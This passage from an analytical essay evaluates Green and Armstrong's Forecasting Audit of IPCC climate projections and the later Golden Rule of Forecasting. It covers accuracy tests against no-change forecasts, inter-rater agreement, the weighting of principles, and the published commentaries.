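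They then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year. They divided its total error by that of the no-change forecast, so a ratio below 1 means the projection was more accurate. For forecasts starting from each year between 1991 and 2007, the ratio was 0.84 on the Hadley data and 0.95 on a satellite record. For forecasts starting only from 1991, it was 0.98 on the Hadley data and 1.82 on the satellite record. These results cover just 17 years, but the projection was slightly more accurate in three of the four comparisons.

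In their test on the years 1851 to 1975, the projection's errors were 7.7 times as large as those of the no-change forecast, and 12.6 times as large for forecasts 91 to 100 years ahead. They justified using these years on the grounds that greenhouse gases were already growing exponentially. But exponential growth from a small base adds little at first, and the IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year was for the much larger emissions it expected after 1990. The IPCC never claimed that a century of mostly modest emissions would warm the world by 3°C, as that rate implies. A fair test would have run a climate model with the emissions of the time.

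The 2011 testimony made the result look stronger than it was. It presented the ratios as the errors of "IPCC (2007)" forecasts from 1851 through 2007, although the warming rate came from 1992 and the test stopped in 1975, before most of the recent warming. According to Fildes and Kourentzes, the models' best estimate by 2007 was warming of about 0.02°C a year for the next two decades, even under high emissions.

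In a more useful comparison, Fildes and Kourentzes tested several statistical methods against a Hadley Centre climate model that starts each forecast from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. It was the only such model they knew of with a suitable record of past forecasts. The table gives the average error in °C for some of the methods.

| Method | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
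|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.273 |
| Linear trend (Holt's method) | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.355 | 0.306 |
| Neural network using carbon dioxide emissions | 0.154 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| Hadley Centre climate model | – | 0.127 | – | – |
| Number of forecasts | 60 | 16 | 50 | 30 |

The no-change forecast does well over the longer test periods, which include decades with little warming. For 1992 to 2007, however, its errors were more than twice as large as those of a simple trend, and the climate model's errors were 37% smaller than those of the no-change forecast. The simple trend was also more accurate than the climate model, which gives some support to the auditors' preference for simple methods, but not to their choice of the no-change forecast.

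Fildes and Kourentzes agreed with the auditors that the case for the models in the IPCC report rested mainly on physics rather than on a record of accurate forecasts. They thought it hard to justify acting on the models' policy implications without such a record. But they didn't think accuracy on past data should be the dominant test, because the models have to work at carbon dioxide levels that nobody has yet observed. Their results also gave no support to people who reject global warming altogether.

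The climate scientist Noel Keenlyside welcomed the study but doubted that its results were robust. In *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"* (2011), he pointed out that the rankings depend heavily on the period and the horizon. The linear trend, for example, ties for best in one column of the table and comes last in the others. Sixteen overlapping ten-year forecasts also contain very few independent events.

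Keenlyside also doubted that tests over a decade reveal much about projections for a century, because natural swings in the oceans matter a lot over ten years, while greenhouse gases dominate over a hundred. Fildes and Kourentzes had found it implausible that models with poor accuracy over decades would do well over longer periods. Keenlyside's explanation shows how they could, but it also means that success over a decade would be limited evidence for the longer projections.

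The climate models did much worse on local temperatures. At six places around the world, their ten-year errors were 2.7 times those of the no-change forecast. But these simulations didn't start from observed conditions, so there was no reason to expect their warm and cool years to match the real ones. Huard (2011) similarly objected to treating climate simulations as deterministic forecasts, as a related study cited by Fildes and Kourentzes had done.

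### The bet with Al Gore

In 2007 Armstrong challenged former US Vice President Al Gore to a ten-year bet that a no-change forecast would be more accurate than any forecast Gore supported. Each would put up $10,000, and the money would go to the winner's favorite charity. Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score as if Gore had accepted, using the IPCC's warming rate of 0.03°C a year as Gore's forecast. In May 2014, measured against the satellite record Armstrong had chosen, the errors of that forecast were 27% larger than those of Armstrong's.

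Schmidt called the challenge "essentially a bet on year to year weather noise." Armstrong's own odds support this description, since he thought he had about a one in three chance of losing over ten years but was almost certain he would win over a hundred. He could easily lose the bet even if he was right, so the result couldn't show much about who was right.

### How the forecasts have turned out

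In 2009 Green and colleagues published a benchmark forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. In NASA's surface temperature record, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all outside that range, and 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than 2008. Natural variation in the Pacific widened that gap somewhat by making 2008 relatively cool and 2024 relatively warm. In 2014 Green and Armstrong forecast that temperatures through 2113 would stay within 0.5°C of 2013, and wrote that there was no need to worry about climate change. The year 2024 was outside that range as well.

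A longer comparison can start in 1991, the base year Green and colleagues used for their own short test. NASA's record shows about 0.8°C of warming from 1991 to 2025. The IPCC's 1992 rate implies 1.0°C, which is about 0.2°C too high, while the no-change forecast was about 0.8°C too low.

One successful projection could be luck. When a study found that a past model forecast had matched the recent temperature rise, Schmidt told Carbon Brief that the result added to the evidence but wouldn't change anyone's mind (*What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?*). In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, including Schmidt, published a much broader check, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, which compared 17 projections from between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. That rose to 14 after the researchers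 accounted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels and other influences the modelers had assumed and those that occurred.

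## Whether an audit score shows how good a forecast is

Green and Armstrong rated the IPCC's procedures very poorly in 2007, yet the no-change forecast they preferred has since been less accurate than the IPCC's 1992 projection. One such case can't refute the Forecasting Audit, because a badly made forecast can be accurate by luck, and Armstrong claimed that better procedures give more accurate forecasts on average.

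To test whether an audit score shows how good a forecast is, someone would have to audit many forecasts without knowing the outcomes, then check whether the ones with better scores had smaller errors. The test would also need scores that don't depend much on who does the rating.

### Do raters agree?

Before they compared their ratings, Green and Armstrong gave the IPCC chapter nearly identical averages of −1.37 and −1.35, on the scale from −2 to +2. But two raters can reach the same average while disagreeing about every principle. The ratings below are an invented example.

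| Principle | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −2 |
| C | −2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

These raters never choose the same number, and on principles A and B they disagree about whether the forecaster followed or violated the principle.

Counting how often two raters reach the same verdict would be better, but raters will often agree by chance when most verdicts are violations. In the final IPCC ratings, 81% of the rated principles were violated. If each rater had picked 81% of the principles at random and called them violated, the two would still have agreed on about 69% of the list (0.81 × 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.19). Agreement would have to be well above 69% to mean much, and Green and Armstrong didn't report how often they agreed. They labeled 12 violations "apparent", in some cases because they disagreed about how clear the violation was, but that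 label doesn't cover the disagreements they settled by marking a principle as not rated.

Armstrong and Green worked separately, but both had helped develop the audit program, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would agree. Nobody else had repeated the audit by the time they published. In 2018, they still used their own audit of the IPCC as their example of the Forecasting Audit in use. Others may have used the checklist by then, but an independent audit would have been a more persuasive example.

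Raters can apply a long checklist consistently in some settings. Armstrong and Green report high agreement among people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who rated print advertisements against 195 principles of persuasion. That task is easier than a forecasting audit in one important way, because the rater can see the whole advertisement. An auditor has to work out from a document what the forecasters did, and Green and Armstrong sometimes couldn't tell whether the IPCC chapter contained the information they wanted.

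### Are the principles clear enough?

Amstrup and colleagues, the USGS researchers who answered the polar bear audit, called the principles "too ambiguous and subjective" for auditing scientific work. Green and Armstrong acknowledged that rating takes judgment, because a procedure may fit a principle in some respects and not in others. As safeguards, the auditors used more than one rater, settled differences and published the results. Green and Armstrong posted their final IPCC ratings online, and the three polar bear auditors reached consensus on every principle and listed the outcomes.

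Publication is a safeguard because it allowed critics to challenge particular ratings, such as the one on independence from politics. Consensus is a much weaker safeguard, since people who talk until they agree may end up sharing a mistake. Under the checklist's Principle 14.12, which addresses a similar danger, forecasters should not assess uncertainty in an unstructured group meeting, because groups are typically overconfident.

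Amstrup and colleagues' objection is too sweeping, because some principles leave little room for judgment. Under Principle 13.30, forecasters should not compare methods by their root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight. A rater can usually check that in the error tables. But to rate "Select simple methods unless empirical evidence calls for a more complex approach," a rater has to decide which evidence counts, and people who disagree about the subject will probably disagree about the rating too.

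### Should all violations count alike?

The published tallies give every violation the same weight, however strong the evidence for the principle. For example, the IPCC's 60 clear violations include those of Principles 14.10 and 13.26. Principle 14.10, on safety factors for prediction intervals, is based on what Armstrong called speculation, while six studies support Principle 13.26, on out-of-sample tests.

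Of those 60 violations, 23 fall under "evaluating methods". In the 2001 chapter, only three of those 23 principles have strong empirical support, and Armstrong wrote "None" under "source of evidence" for 14 of the 23.

Several principles also overlap. The auditors listed "Compare reasonable methods" and "Compare forecasts generated by different methods" as separate violations. Under "selecting methods", they added "Compare track records of various forecasting methods" and "Examine the value of alternative forecasting methods." A forecaster who never compared methods would violate all four, so one serious omission can count as four violations.

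The auditors also seem to have overlooked some of the conditions that Armstrong attached to the principles. Principle 13.22 calls for error measures that are not sensitive to how hard a series is to forecast, but Armstrong wrote that it applies only when someone generalizes across series that differ in difficulty. Green and Armstrong audited forecasts of one series, global average temperature, but still listed the principle as clearly violated. They may have been thinking of the other variables on which the chapter assesses climate models, such as the daily temperature range, but their article doesn't explain the rating.

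Green and Armstrong addressed the weighting problem by arguing that violating any one of four principles, including the one on out-of-sample tests, makes a forecast invalid. If that's right, the total number of violations hardly matters, because a forecaster could follow every other principle and still have an invalid forecast. The other 68 violations would then add little to the case against the IPCC's forecasts.

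Research that Armstrong and Green reviewed in 2018 provides a better defense of equal weights. They recommend "knowledge models", which add up the effects of all the factors known to matter, with equal weights unless there is strong evidence for different ones. In ten of 13 studies, such models were more accurate than regression models, which estimate the weights from past data. So a score can be useful even if its weights are crude. But Armstrong and Green also tell forecasters to discard a factor unless the direction of its effect is obvious or experiments support it. That rule might exclude the principle on safety factors, and equal weights don't prevent one omission from being counted several times.

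### Do the principles carry over to physical science?

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) lists climate, groundwater and mine yields among the subjects its approach applies to. Green and Armstrong put the burden of proof on the modelers, arguing that the IPCC's authors, if they knew the principles, should have presented evidence to justify departing from them. The auditors also asked other researchers for relevant principles missing from the checklist and received none.

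The critics answered that a model built on physical laws differs in kind from a statistical model fitted to past data, as Schmidt had argued about the IPCC audit. Amstrup and colleagues added that corporate and government leaders rely on general circulation models. This reliance is poor evidence that the models are accurate, since leaders often rely on bad forecasts, which is why Armstrong wanted audits.

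The auditors' demand for evidence is reasonable, but it also applies to their own principles. One guideline in the 2015 paper is to use only procedures validated under conditions similar to those of the forecast. By that standard, researchers need to test a principle on physical systems before a rater can fairly apply it to a climate model. To support the principle of simplicity, Armstrong and Green cite 32 papers, in which complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones. The examples they describe include business and economic series and high school dropout rates, which differ greatly from the physics of the atmosphere.

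Weather forecasting is a more relevant case because it relies on elaborate physical simulations, and Armstrong and Green themselves describe its forecasts as well calibrated for a few days ahead. When forecasters give a 40% chance of rain, it rains about 40% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule against complex models in uncertain situations. Armstrong and Green credit the quick feedback forecasters get on whether they were right. That explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason to trust a forecast for the year 2100 less than one for later this week. The principle on feedback therefore seems to apply to physical science better than the one on simplicity.

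### Do better scores go with smaller errors?

There is good evidence that some individual principles improve accuracy. Across 30 studies that Armstrong found, averaging several forecasts reduced error by 12.5% compared with the typical single forecast. There is also some evidence for keeping forecasts independent of politics, a principle that Armstrong graded as common sense in 2001. Armstrong and Green cite a study of 29 Israeli political polls, in which 71% of the polls from the most independent pollsters were relatively accurate and 60% of those from the least independent were relatively inaccurate.

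A total score also includes principles that have little to do with accuracy. Principle 1.1, "Describe decisions that might be affected by the forecasts", is meant to make forecasts more useful. Under principle 13.11, which is to test whether the client understands the methods, Armstrong wrote that an easily understood method might be preferable "even if it reduces accuracy". A forecaster who followed that advice could raise the audit score while making the forecast less accurate.

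Researchers have tested some sets of rules as a package. Rule-based forecasting uses 99 rules to weight several simple methods of extending a trend. On 90 annual series from a forecasting competition, its errors six years ahead were 42% smaller than those of an equally weighted average of forecasts. It had little or no advantage where trends were weak or knowledge of the subject was poor. This is decent evidence that many rules can work well together, but the rules were used to produce the forecasts, not to rate a document.

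The medical evidence is also about a whole checklist. Deaths fell after hospitals adopted a 19-item checklist, but the study compared deaths before and after adoption, so something else in the hospitals could have contributed. Armstrong and Green also cite a review which found that checklists help even when practitioners already know the steps. This evidence supports Armstrong's advice that forecasters go through the list before choosing a procedure, but it is much weaker support for using an outsider's score to judge a finished forecast.

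The closest parallel to an audit score comes from advertising. Armstrong, Green and two colleagues used the 195 persuasion principles to predict which advertisement was more effective in each of 96 pairs.

| Way of predicting the better advertisement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Novices' judgment | 54% |
| Judgment of people with advertising experience | 55% |
| Copy testing (showing the advertisements to people and asking how likely they are to buy) | 59% |
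| Score based on the 195 principles | 75% |

Here a total score did predict an outcome, and much better than the alternatives did. The score gave more weight to principles with better evidence, but it predicted nearly as well when the researchers evened out the weights across groups of principles. The result is about persuasion, so it can't validate the Forecasting Audit, but researchers could easily copy the design. They could collect pairs of old forecasts of the same quantity, have outsiders audit them without knowing the outcomes, and count how often the forecast with the better score was more accurate.

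### The Golden Rule

Armstrong and his colleagues later wrote much shorter checklists. They derived the 28 guidelines in their 2015 paper from one "Golden Rule", to be conservative. They had begun with the idea that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain, but found that this led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade, a forecast of low growth may conflict with what economists know. So they defined a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. Under that definition, a forecast of substantial warming could be conservative if the physics supports it.

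In a draft of *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) reported that every comparison they found supported the guidelines. The published version counts papers instead of comparisons, and three of those papers went against the guidelines. Armstrong and Green revised the checklist again in 2018.

| Version | Evidence | Average error reduction from following one guideline | Extra error from violating one |
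|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 draft | 150 comparisons, all in support | 28% | – |
| 2015 paper | 105 papers, 102 in support | 31% | 44% |
| 2018 revision | 90 papers, on 19 of the 28 guidelines | 29% | 40% |

The last two columns show the same effect in opposite directions. If following a guideline cuts the error from 100 to 69, violating it raises the error from 69 to 100, an increase of roughly 44%.

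These averages are less reliable than they look. In the 2015 paper, seven of the 28 guidelines have no comparative evidence, and only 20 have an estimate of how much they reduce error. Half of those 20 estimates are each based on a single paper. The average weights every guideline equally, so the one on combining different methods, which has 14 papers, counts no more than the one on unaided judgment, which has one. Weighting every paper equally instead lowers the average error reduction from 31% to about 25%. Some estimates also changed a lot between the draft and the published paper. For the guideline on seasonal patterns that vary from year to year, the estimated error reduction fell from 25% to 4%.

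Armstrong and Green expect errors to "accumulate as more guidelines are violated". That is a reasonable guess rather than a result, and the average for one guideline doesn't show how much ten violations would increase the error. If each violation raised the error by 44% and the effects multiplied, ten of them would make the error 38 times as large, which nobody claims. The benefits must overlap somewhat, since four of the guidelines recommend some form of combining forecasts.

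### Objections to the Golden Rule

The *Journal of Business Research* published four commentaries with the 2015 paper. In one of them, *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) broadly accepted the advice to be conservative but thought the evidence for many guidelines "slight" and the error reductions "highly uncertain". They offered two counterexamples.

In one, they tested several methods on 998 monthly series from a forecasting competition. The damped trend, which extends a recent trend but gradually flattens it, came first overall. ARIMA, a family of statistical models that they regarded as violating the rule, came second. On series where the ranking of the methods stayed stable over time, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than some simpler methods.

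Fildes and Petropoulos wrote that the damped trend fails the Golden Rule because it allows for trends and seasonal patterns, although it accords with the rule in other respects. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) replied in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* that the damped trend satisfies most of the relevant guidelines and beat ARIMA in all eight groups of series, and they concluded that the example favors the rule. So forecasting experts disagreed about whether the most accurate method in the test had followed the rule. Amstrup and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about the audit, but here it can't be due to ignorance of forecasting research.

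For the other counterexample, Fildes and Petropoulos forecast the price of gasoline from four variables, once with equal weights and once with weights estimated by regression. Equal weights did worse overall, especially with more data and at longer horizons. With only 24 months of data, they were slightly better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse after that. Green and colleagues accepted the textbook that supplied this example as a fourth paper against the guidelines. They also conceded that following the Golden Rule may not improve accuracy for every problem, though they thought forecasters should expect it to.

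In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) welcomed the checklist but objected to three of its guidelines on trends. One is to be cautious when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. Gardner regularly forecasts redemptions of frequent flyer miles. Mergers and policy changes often leave him with a short relevant history, but he still has strong reasons to expect growth. He also knew of no evidence for flattening a short-term trend toward a long-term one, and noted that every lasting change begins as a short-term departure from the old trend.

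Gardner preferred to let a statistical model estimate from the data how much to flatten the trend, which leaves less to the forecaster's judgment. Green and colleagues admitted they had no comparative studies for the guideline on conflicting trends and only one for the guideline on long horizons. They argued that forecasters should still follow both until there is better evidence, because the logic is sound. That may be good advice for someone who has to choose a method today, but it is a poor reason to mark down a forecaster like Gardner who has specific knowledge of the case.

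The remaining commentaries concerned what makes a forecast good. *The golden rule of forecasting* (Soyer and Hogarth, 2015) stressed the importance of highly improbable events. Goodwin, who had commented on the polar bear audit, wrote in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015) that researchers still had to find out how far the guidelines apply to probabilities and prediction intervals. Green and colleagues agreed that this needed research. The 2014 draft had dealt only with point forecasts, which give a single number. A method can have a small average error on such forecasts and still badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.
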